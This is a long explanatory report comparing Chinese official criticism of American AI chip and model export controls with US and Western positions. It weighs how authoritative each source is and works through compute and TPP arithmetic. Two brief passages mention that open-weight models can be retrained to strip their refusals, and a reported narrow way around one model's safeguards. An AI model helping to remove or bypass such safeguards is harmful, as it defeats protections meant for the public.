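# Chinese official criticism of American frontier AI governance, compared with Western positions on AI regulation

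## Who speaks for China, and the technical terms of the dispute

On 16 November 2026 the United States restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips in other countries' data centres. Within a day, China's Foreign Ministry had called the rule "economic coercion" and its Commerce Ministry had called it an abuse of export controls.

The exchange was part of a long dispute over frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them. Since 2022 Washington has limited China's access to the hardware behind these models, citing national security. Chinese ministries and state media reply that Washington wants to hold back a rival, breaks the rules it sets for others, and is splitting the world into technological camps. The positions of American AI companies and European governments often differ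 from both Washington's and Beijing's.

A headline that begins "China says" may be based on a speech by the president or on one columnist's opinion. The two sides also argue about technical subjects such as chips, model weights and distillation, and a reader who doesn't know how these work can't tell a good argument from a poor one.

### How much each Chinese source commits the government

The usual guide to official Chinese statements is *China's Forbearance Has Limits* (Godwin and Miller 2013), a study for the US National Defense University on reading them for signs of war. It sets out three hierarchies of statements, one for leaders speaking in person, one for the state and its Foreign Ministry, and one for People's Daily, the newspaper of the Communist Party's Central Committee. A statement's weight depends on the office behind it. The study focuses on border wars and Taiwan and leaves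 out the Commerce Ministry, so applying it to AI takes some inference.

Xi Jinping, the party general secretary and president, is China's most senior voice, and his keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 is the closest thing the country has to a settled national position on AI. In the official English text, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), he called on countries to encourage open source and to build a fairer system of global governance. Officials below him now have to keep to those lines. A leader of his rank speaks in general terms. Xi urged all sides to oppose overstretching national security in AI, but the line names no country in *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026), a summary by the state-run news site ECNS. Global Times' *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC* (2026) opens with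 the remark that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", which doesn't name one either, though Washington would have understood that both remarks meant the United States.

The premier, Li Qiang, matters here mostly because he signs regulations, which commit a government much further than speeches do. In April 2026 he signed two that let Chinese authorities investigate foreign firms and governments, refuse people entry and seize assets, according to NDTV's *Under Cover Of Trade Truce With Trump, China Expands Economic Pressure Toolkit*. The Straits Times' *How China has expanded its economic toolkit during its trade truce* (2026) cites a report by Xinhua, the state news agency, that one of them, which covers "unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction", could apply to the spillover of another country's export controls.

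Most of the quotable criticism comes from a much lower level, the Foreign Ministry's daily briefings. In a typical exchange, recorded in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026), the state broadcaster CCTV asked about Xi's speech of that morning, and Lin went through Xi's points largely in Xi's words. Godwin and Miller rank a briefing answer as the lowest level of official protest, below a spokesperson's statement, a ministry statement and, highest of all, a statement in the name of the Chinese government. The "economic coercion" line of November expressed the government's real position, but it was a briefing answer. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that spokesperson Guo Jiakun was replying to a question and promised "necessary" steps, which Guo did not define.

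The Commerce Ministry's words deserve closer attention because it can act on them. In February 2026 it banned exports of dual-use goods (goods with both civilian and military uses) to 20 Japanese entities. It also responded to the American rule more pointedly than Guo did, warning that China would take countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Even so, the ministry's protests are a poor predictor of retaliation. In May 2025 it demanded that Washington correct its "erroneous practices" over guidance against Huawei's AI chips, while Beijing continued lifting earlier retaliation, including a ban on rare-earth exports, according to Star Tribune's *China blasts new US rule banning use of Huawei's Ascend*.

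State media are harder to place. Xinhua is a good source for officials' words, but Godwin and Miller do not count its own commentary as authoritative unless Xinhua marks it as authorised. In People's Daily, editorials and the "commentator articles" one step below them speak for the Central Committee, while most of the rest of the paper does not. A column under the pen name Zhong Sheng, a pun on "voice of the centre", falls in between, and experts disagree about its status. An analysis from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, treated the column's 2025 pieces on tariffs as a coherent statement of the Party's worldview. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) notes that the China scholar Michael Swaine once called the column quasi-authoritative but later demoted it to a prominent kind of non-authoritative comment. Godwin and Miller reserve authoritative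 press comment for People's Daily, so an editorial in China Daily, the state's English-language newspaper for foreign readers, is best read as the case officials are happy for foreigners to hear, without committing them to it.

Global Times is a nationalist mass-market paper under People's Daily, and foreign reporters quote it constantly because it publishes quickly and writes rudely. Swaine, in *Chinese Leadership and Elite Responses to the U.S. Pacific Pivot*, cites Miller's judgment that nothing in it is authoritative in any meaningful sense, because it is a commercial venture and does not represent its parent paper. RAND's *The Signal and the Noise* (2021) describes how the editor of Global Times wrote that year that Chinese missiles would probably hit Australian soil if Australian troops came to fight in the Taiwan Strait. No ministry repeated the threat, no military movement backed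 it up, and RAND's analysts concluded that Beijing was not seriously threatening force. The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss told The China Project that Global Times does show how far public argument may go before the censors step in.

Global Times also prints ministry statements at length, sometimes in the same article as its pundits, which makes the two easy to confuse. Its main story on the November chip rule quoted Guo's complaint, made on behalf of the Foreign Ministry, that the United States "unreasonably suppresses" China's high-tech industries. A few paragraphs later Chen Hong, an academic at East China Normal University, spoke of "technological containment" and of power struggles inside the American government. Chen was giving a personal view. Editors chose to print it and censors let it stand, so it is plainly acceptable in Beijing, but no official has to defend it or act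 on it. "Containment" is a fair label for the Chinese charge, though the spokesperson's word that day was "suppresses".

When Swaine studied China's reaction to the American military and diplomatic "pivot" to Asia in 2012, he found a handful of authoritative comments, mostly mild, and roughly a hundred sharper pieces from less authoritative sources. On chips in 2026, the two ministries made the sharp comments themselves, which suggests that the subject ranks high with the leadership.

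Arguments based on a single English adjective also need caution, because a translator chose the word. Mokry (2022), in *What is Lost in Translation?*, compared 91 Chinese foreign policy statements with their official English versions and found differences in more than half. To take a small example, Xinhua's English version of Guo's reply used "wantonly" to describe how the United States interfered with China's trade, while that of Global Times used "blatantly".

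### What governments are trying to control

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a procedure for multiplying them. The weights are random at the start of training. The developer's software feeds in text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, checks how well the model predicted the next token, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After trillions of tokens, the weights encode the model's abilities.

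All that nudging is arithmetic, and the capacity to do it is compute. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per weight per token: two to make the prediction and about four to work out the corrections. For a model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of text, that gives

6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

Suppose one advanced chip gets through 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a round figure for illustration. Ten thousand such chips would finish the job in about a week. With 330 it would take seven months. The smaller number is not an idle choice: about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips is roughly the amount of rented computing power at which the new American licence requirement begins, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. (SI, for "super intelligence", has been the Trump administration's official term for AI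 since September 2026.)

Compute appeals to governments as something to regulate because chips are physical goods that officials can count and someone has to ship, and few companies can make the best ones. Export controls require an exporter to get a government licence before sending listed goods, software or technology abroad, or forbid the export altogether. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the system. Its first sweeping controls on AI chips date from 7 October 2022, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Officials start from a presumption of refusal for some buyers and decide case by case for others. Since January 2026, according to the bureau's *News and Updates* (2026), they have decided case by case on sales to China of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip. The applicant must show that the sale will not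 reduce the supply for American customers and that the Chinese buyer screens its own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chip.

American licence rules can apply to dealings between other countries, which Chinese officials call "long-arm jurisdiction". In May 2026 the bureau clarified that suppliers need a licence to provide advanced chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the company itself is in another country, as the trade lawyers Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) explain. The rules also cover certain products made outside the United States. In June 2026 the German firm Bosch agreed to pay a $36 million penalty for sending foreign-made sensors and car software to Huawei.

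An engineer in Shanghai can avoid controls on chip shipments by sending a training job to a data centre in Malaysia and downloading the result, because no hardware crosses a border. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced compute by renting abroad and another 7 per cent by smuggling, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). Those estimates predate the November rule, but they explain why Washington turned from shipments to rentals.

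Producing a model's weights may take thousands of chips and months of work, but the finished weights are files, and anyone with a copy can run the model without repeating the training. A developer that keeps its weights secret can sell access over the internet, watch for misuse and cut off customers. A government that wants to keep such a model at home can demand better security against theft or require a licence before the files go abroad, but these controls fail if the weights leak even once.

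Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and train it further, including to remove the refusals its makers built in. Chinese officials usually call this "open source", although strictly that term also requires the training code and enough information about the data for others to rebuild the model. A government has few ways to control open-weight models. It can stop developers on its own soil from releasing the weights, or it can restrict users on its own soil after release. The United States has done the latter by banning government agencies from using DeepSeek, a Chinese company known for open-weight models. The Global Times reported a Foreign Ministry protest over the ban in October 2026.

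Distillation transfers a model's abilities to another model without access to the first model's weights. The developer of one model, the "student", trains it on the answers of another, the "teacher". For example, the developer might ask the teacher how many days lie between 27 February and 3 March 2028. The teacher answers that 2028 is a leap year, so February has 29 days, which leaves two days to the end of the month and three more in March, five in all. The developer collects a hundred thousand such answers and adjusts the student's weights until the student gives a high probability to each successive word the teacher wrote. The student can then handle dates that were not in the collection, because the answers showed the method as well as the result. If the developer can also see the probability the teacher gave every alternative word, the student learns more from each answer, which is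 one reason for companies to hide those figures.

The student picks up some of the teacher's skills, mostly those the questions covered, and may pick up mistakes too, so it is not a full copy. But its developer skips much of the expensive trial and error behind the original, so distillation can partly make up for a shortage of chips. A company or government that wants to prevent it has to control access to the teacher through identity checks, usage limits, contract terms and penalties. This is difficult because a hundred thousand questions from a distiller can look much like those from a good customer. The technique itself is legitimate, and AI companies routinely use it to turn their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about distilling another company's model without permission.

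### The four Chinese arguments

The containment argument is that American chip controls aim to hold back China's development, whatever security purpose Washington gives for them. The double-standards complaint is that Americans condemn Chinese firms for practices, above all distillation, that American firms also use. Chinese critics also call safety a pretext, and suspect that American labs and politicians who warn of dangerous AI mainly want to slow their Chinese rivals. When Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning objected to "exclusive groupings" in AI on 16 November 2026, according to Global Times, she was criticizing the American practice of forming technology alliances that leave China out.

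## The American government's position: keep the lead, regulate lightly, control exports

The American case begins with a prediction that AI will determine which countries are powerful. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House released in July 2025, says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain the economic and military benefits. It compares the contest to the space race. Many in Congress agree. A member of the U.S. House proposed an amendment in June 2026 that described AI as transforming "military affairs and the balance of power" and called chip controls a bipartisan priority of several administrations.

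If the prediction is right, a Chinese lead would be dangerous. Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that authoritarian governments had already used AI to strengthen their militaries, intelligence services and surveillance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's remote-access rule of November 2026, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), contains the most specific list of fears: weapons of mass destruction, better conventional weapons, cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms and disinformation.

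Vance also warned in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. American law binds American developers but not Chinese ones, so on this view heavy rules at home slow only American companies. A delay of a few months would then be enough for a rival a few months behind to catch up.

The export controls follow from the same reasoning. The United States and its allies design and make the best chips, and the same compute can serve civilian or military purposes. A cluster that trains a shopping assistant one month can train a model to find flaws in an enemy's software the next. The bureau therefore looks mainly at where a company has its headquarters and gives much less weight to how it says it will use the chips.

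American officials have openly made keeping the lead a goal. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead in advanced chips was no longer enough and that the country needed "as large of a lead as possible". The Trump administration used similar language in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) cited "the need to maintain the United States' technological superiority". American officials therefore agree with Beijing that they want to stay ahead, but they argue that the country needs the lead to be safe.

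### From the first chip controls to the Diffusion Rule

The October 2022 controls stopped Nvidia from selling its best data-centre chips to China without a licence, which officials would normally refuse. They also limited the development and production in China of certain types of chip and the equipment for making them, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association (2023), the American chipmakers' lobby.

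Within weeks, Nvidia found a way round the rule, which applied only to chips that were both fast at processing and fast at passing data to one another. It slowed the connections and sold the resulting chips to China as the A800 and later the H800. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the connection test and began to judge chips by their processing power. It also extended the licence requirement to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. In a companion rule on chip-making equipment, the bureau said it wanted to keep China and other embargoed countries from modernising their militaries and to weaken their ability to violate human rights.

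The measure of processing power, called total processing performance or TPP, matters for everything that came later. It is twice the number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can do in a second at its peak, in trillions, times the number of bits in the numbers it is working on. The doubling counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Nvidia advertises the H200 at about 1,979 trillion such operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its score is

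1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

Multiplying by the number of bits keeps the comparison fair, because a chip that does half as many operations on numbers twice as long gets the same score.

In its last week in office, in January 2025, the Biden administration used this measure to ration AI chips for most of the world. The Diffusion Rule sorted countries into three tiers, according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). The United States and 18 close allies had no limit on chips. Exports to China and the other arms-embargoed countries faced a presumption of refusal. All other countries, including India, Israel and Poland, got a default national allowance of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H200s. Governments that gave Washington satisfactory security commitments could get up to twice that amount.

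The rule also put export controls on the weights of some models. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025), it covered closed-weight models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, about 17 times the number calculated earlier for a model with 100 billion weights. Sending such weights abroad would have required a licence unless an exception applied, and officials would have refused licences by default for countries outside a list of friendly ones. The control also applied to models that foreign companies trained abroad on controlled American hardware. It did not cover open-weight models.

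Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would scrap it. The Commerce Department said the rule would have stifled American innovation and insulted dozens of friendly countries by treating them as second-tier. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) also mentions protests from industry, partners and allies. The department promised a replacement "in the future", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, and the replacement came eighteen months later.

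In the meantime, Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries appeared to be able to buy advanced chips. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* traces this gap in the controls to the May 2025 announcement. Nobody knows how many chips the subsidiaries bought in the following year. When the department closed the gap, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) dated the licence requirement back to November 2023. On that reading, the requirement had applied throughout.

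### Light rules at home

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI, which had required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. The Action Plan, released in July, recommended removing federal rules that hinder AI, steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome AI laws, and encouraging American open-weight models. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

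The plan assigns a unit of the Commerce Department to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It creates no general legal requirement that models pass such an evaluation before release.

America's AI Action Plan takes a more commercial approach to exports than the Biden administration did. The plan calls for American companies to sell allies whole packages of chips, models and software, so that the world builds on American technology rather than China's. It also recommends denying advanced compute to adversaries, closing gaps in the controls on chip-making equipment, and exploring chips that can report their own location. The administration has since added a memorandum and an advisory against the unauthorised distillation of American models.

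### Selling the H200 to China

The administration soon wanted to sell chips to China too. On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could ship the H200 to approved Chinese customers, and the rule took effect on 15 January 2026. It allows case-by-case review of chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory speed under a set limit, which includes the H200 but not Nvidia's newer chips.

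Besides requiring the tests and certificates described earlier, the rule caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what American customers have received. If Americans had bought 100,000 H200s, 50,000 could go to China, as many as the Diffusion Rule would by default have allowed the whole of India. According to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), the government would also presumably collect a 25 per cent tariff on chips that enter the United States for the compulsory laboratory test.

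Trump said the sales would support American jobs and manufacturing. In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had argued that such sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and deprive Huawei of revenue to fund its next chip. This strategic argument is serious, but it is hard to reconcile with the rationale for the October 2022 controls. If Chinese access to computing power threatens American security, half the American supply of a powerful chip is a lot to offer. The bureau answers that the conditions on the sales keep China's computing capability from overtaking America's. That protects the American lead but does much less to keep the Chinese military from using the chips' capabilities.

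The rule also makes it harder for a Chinese buyer to install an H200 in Malaysia than in Shanghai. A licence for Shanghai may be granted, but one for Malaysia faces a presumption of refusal. If the purpose were only to prevent military use, one would expect the reverse, because American officials can presumably inspect a data centre in Malaysia more easily than one in Shanghai.

### The models held back in June 2026

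In June 2026 the administration moved towards the kind of control over models that it had said it didn't want. A new executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement.

On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced Claude models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) treats the resulting arrangement as licensing in practice.

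"Light" is a fair description of the amount of written law, but a poor one of the power officials have used. The administration can fairly reply that a request is not a licence, and that using an export power against particular models is different from making every developer apply for permission. But a company that watched its competitor lose its best products for 19 days is unlikely to see the next request as optional. Under a published licensing system, developers would at least know what the tests are and how to appeal. The Information reported that, as of early November, the administration was refusing to release information on the framework.

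### No to international regulation

The administration is more consistent about international rules. It declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration in February 2025. The Action Plan says that international bodies have pushed burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the United Nations Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". He preferred to rely on free citizens, cooperation between statesmen and the independence of nations.

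Washington objects to a global AI regulator partly on grounds of sovereignty, because it would give China a say over American companies, and partly because of the AI race, since it doubts that Beijing would hold its own companies to the same rules.

Trump repeated the refusal in front of Xi at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Trump called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" that need careful management, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*.

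Reports differ on one word in Trump's next sentence. Asianet Newsable, using a report from the Indian agency ANI, quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI". Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026) and the Yonhap report in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails 'super intelligence' while calls for caution at APEC summit* also have "globalist". IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relied on White House press pool reports, has "robust regulation".

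The difference matters because "globalist" would limit the objection to international bodies, while "robust" would extend it to any strict rule, including an American one. "Globalist" is probably right, since several news agencies report it, it suits a speech to foreign leaders, and it matches what Kratsios said a year earlier. But the objection to anything that would "control or stifle" the technology is broad enough to cover domestic law too. IANS notes that Trump did not name any rule to withdraw or any new action to take.

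Washington does accept some rules that cross borders. Three days before Trump's speech, it had issued one that applies to data centres worldwide.

### The remote-access rule

As Chinese companies turned to renting chips abroad, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier advice from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that providing computing capacity was a service and not an export, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology. It calls the new rule restricting remote access a significant policy shift.

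The rule, in force since 19 November, mainly regulates the seller of the chips. A company that sends advanced chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States needs a licence if it knows, or is aware of a high probability, that the centre will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP. The same threshold applies to access for companies from Macau and 21 other countries under American arms embargoes. Officials decide licence applications case by case.

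To find out how many chips that is, one divides 12 million by the score of a single chip. For the H200,

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96,

so the 758th chip crosses the line. The bureau did not translate its threshold into hardware. The lawyers writing in National Law Review did so, using scores they estimated from the manufacturers' figures:

| Chip | Approximate TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12 million | Eligible for case-by-case sale to China |
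|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 758 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 | No |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 | No |

The "about 330" chips that VOA reported are therefore B200s. With H200s, the number is more than twice as high.

The limit is low. Twelve million TPP is at most 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations a second on 8-bit numbers. At that speed, a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the Diffusion Rule's mark for an advanced model, would take

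10²⁶ ÷ (1.5 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 6.7 × 10⁷ seconds,

or a little over two years, and real clusters don't run at their peak. A Chinese company that stays below the line can run models or train small ones, but it can't train a frontier model in any useful time. The threshold does apply to one data centre, or to several that share work as a unit, so a company could in principle rent smaller amounts at unconnected sites.

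A chip supplier must now obtain a data centre's own checks on who rents from it and who owns those renters. If the data centre refuses or can't answer, the bureau presumes that the supplier knows of a violation unless the supplier can clear up the doubt. The rule also applies after the chips are delivered. A data centre that starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold needs a licence for the change of use, and any that was already doing so has 90 days, until the middle of February 2027, to get a licence.

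The bureau exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops and social media, because it thinks they do not pose the same security threat. This supports Washington's claim that it is targeting dangerous uses. But the exemption does not cover systems that generate new content, so a Chinese company that wants to train a customer-service chatbot faces the same control as a military contractor. Morrison Foerster's lawyers describe the controls since 2022 as an effort to limit the compute that Chinese companies can get for frontier models "for military and civilian purposes", which is a fair reading of the rule's scope.

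The text does not cover data centres inside the United States, so it does not stop a Chinese company from renting B200s in Virginia, where American authorities can at least monitor the data centre's operator.

The rule also requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. No licence is needed if the recipient is headquartered in the United States and the exporter files monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with a narrower exception. Singapore and the Emirates had signed a declaration of Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain coalition, on 15 November. Another part of the rule makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to have advanced chips made at foreign factories. Governments that tolerate evasion may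 face import restrictions or tighter export controls.

The same document formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, including the export category written for model weights, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Five months earlier, Washington had used export controls to take two models off the market.

The legal basis is uncertain. The bureau says that rentals have needed a licence since 2023 if a Chinese company uses more than half of a data centre's compute, and it invites companies that broke this rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls such claims about past deployments "contestable". The House of Representatives passed a Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to restrict this kind of access, but the bill has not become law. The bureau had argued for the bill, and WilmerHale suggests it did so because it thought it needed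 the extra authority.

It is also unclear how united the administration is. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies rarely disclose that others wrote their rules, and WilmerHale takes the phrase as a sign of a split over whether to issue the rule.

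A few days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told CNBC that several departments had wanted for months to put Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, on the list of foreign firms that need special licences. He said the decision was up to the Commerce Department. VOA reports that on 16 November, when journalists asked Trump about the disagreement, he said there were "two different views", one friendlier and one more willing to risk a confrontation, and that both were acceptable.

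## China's argument that chip controls are containment

Chinese ministries treat the American rules since 2022 as one policy with one purpose. No official seems to have set the case out as a formal argument, but their statements add up to something like this:

1. The United States invokes national security to restrict ordinary commercial goods.
2. Its rules obstruct trade between China and other countries, as well as America's own trade.
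3. The rules deny developing countries, including China, their right to develop.
4. Therefore the purpose of the rules is American dominance, not safety.

Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun made nearly all of China's containment argument in one answer about the Diffusion Rule (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on January 14, 2025*, 2025). Guo said that the United States was overstretching national security and sabotaging market rules. He called AI "humanity's common asset" and said the United States had chosen to "split the world into tiers" to maintain its supremacy. He said its "real purpose" was to deprive developing countries of the right to make progress.

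The answer combines claims about law, morality and motive. Each needs different evidence, and any of them could be true while the others are false. For example, a government with good intentions can still break trade law.

### What the ministries said, from January 2025 to December 2026

The Commerce Ministry had responded to the Diffusion Rule a day before Guo did. It said the rule expanded long-arm jurisdiction, obstructed third parties' trade with China, and was a "blatant violation" of multilateral trade rules, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US new AI export control rules* (2025). It also cited American companies' complaints that the Biden administration was rushing the rule through.

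Guo's remark about tiers described the rule fairly, but state media made it sound harsher in English. The ministry's own version describes Washington as splitting the world "to maintain its supremacy", while *China voices opposition to US new export rules* (Mo, 2025) describes it as "imposing hierarchy" to maintain its "hegemony".

Four months later the Trump administration dropped the rule and, in the same announcement, promised stronger chip controls. These included guidance warning that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips "anywhere in the world" might violate American export rules. The U.S. Commerce Department soon removed those words (Fortune, 2025). China's Commerce Ministry replied that the substance had not changed and that Washington was even trying to interfere with how Chinese firms used Chinese chips inside China, according to CGTN's *China urges U.S. to correct discriminatory chip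 export guidance* (2025).

The ministry added a complaint it had not made in January, that the guidance broke the consensus the two governments had just reached at trade talks in Geneva. On 21 May it warned that anyone who helped carry out the American measures might be breaking Chinese law. Xinhua's *China calls U.S. attempt to ban Chinese chips "unilateral bullying and protectionism"* (2025) also reports that the ministry said the guidance violated international law and deprived other countries of their right to develop advanced chips and AI.

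The legal warning rested on China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. Article 12 forbids anyone to implement, or help implement, a foreign state's discriminatory measures against Chinese companies, and it lets the injured company sue (Geopolitechs, *China Invokes its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Chip War*). A Shanghai carmaker could therefore be sued in China if it dropped Huawei's chips for fear of American penalties, and would risk those penalties if it kept them. The law does not define "helping", and Geopolitechs knew of only one public case under the article. Beijing has since been more willing to use such powers. In May 2026 the Commerce Ministry issued its first order under related 2021 rules, forbidding compliance with American sanctions on five oil refineries, according to Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026).

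Geopolitechs also quotes Foreign Minister Wang Yi, who said on 20 May 2025 that the United States continued to "suppress and contain" China's legitimate right to development. Wang far outranks a spokesperson, so the accusation of containment comes from a senior official as well as from commentators.

By the time of the remote-access rule, the ministries were using standard wording. On 17 November 2026 both said that Washington had overstretched national security, abused export controls, interfered in China's trade with other countries and disrupted supply chains. The Foreign Ministry added the phrase "long-arm jurisdiction", which it had also used in May 2025. Officials had used much of the same language in quieter months. On 4 June the Commerce Ministry used it to criticise the closing of the loophole for Chinese firms' foreign subsidiaries, according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of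 export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply* (2026).

In November, the Commerce Ministry accused Washington of breaking the "important consensus reached by the two heads of state", as Global Times reported. This is a graver charge than the earlier one, that Washington had breached what trade negotiators agreed in Geneva, and it lets Beijing blame American agencies without blaming Trump. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Commerce Ministry, said that American agencies had "different practices" and that Beijing was showing some patience while Washington decided what it wanted, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. Neither ministry said which term of the consensus the rule had broken.

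The threat was also sharper. In January 2025 the Commerce Ministry had promised "necessary measures", but in November 2026 it promised "countermeasures" if Washington persisted. A week later it extended the suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, as The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) reported, although it could have retaliated simply by letting the suspension lapse.

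The published English versions of the 17 November replies also no longer mention developing countries or humanity's common asset, although the rule singled out Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil. Mao Ning had made the point about a common asset a day earlier, but in answer to a question about the American supply-chain coalition. On the chip rule itself, the ministries complained mainly on behalf of China and its companies.

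Chinese officials were soon questioning American motives and warning of a divided world again. On 1 December the Commerce Ministry called the rule an attempt to suppress China's AI development, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'*. Three days later Guo warned against a "technological iron curtain", as Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs* reported.

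### From chips to models

The order that took Anthropic's models off the market in June 2026 seemed to help Beijing. The Commerce Department required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the extension of export controls to models and access to them unprecedented.

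Yet neither Chinese ministry appears to have commented publicly on the order. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports the lifting of the controls without criticism. One likely reason is that the order changed little for Chinese companies, because Anthropic already refused to serve firms under Chinese control. The order also shut out the British and the Japanese, which makes it hard to cite as a policy to contain China.

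Chinese academics responded sooner. A Fudan University commentary by Yao Xu and Guo Borui, *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), appeared three days after the order. It is a scholarly analysis, not a government statement. It focuses on Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a coalition of democracies and tighter chip controls in an essay on 11 June. Yao and Guo read the essay partly as an attempt to align the company more closely with American national strategy. The day after the essay was published, Washington used export controls against Anthropic. Yao and Guo conclude that a company that relies too heavily on state power may itself be restricted when the state extends its controls.

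Yao and Guo's commentary bears indirectly on the ministries' argument about chips. It quotes Anthropic's reply that the government was worried about a narrow way around one model's safeguards, and that the ability was widely available from other models. If Anthropic was right, the order added little security, which supports the complaint that Washington invokes security too easily. But even if the order was excessive, the security concern behind it may have been sincere. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

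A China Daily opinion article, *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), linked the order more directly to containment. It compared the order to Cold War tactics and described Washington as tightening its grip on frontier AI.

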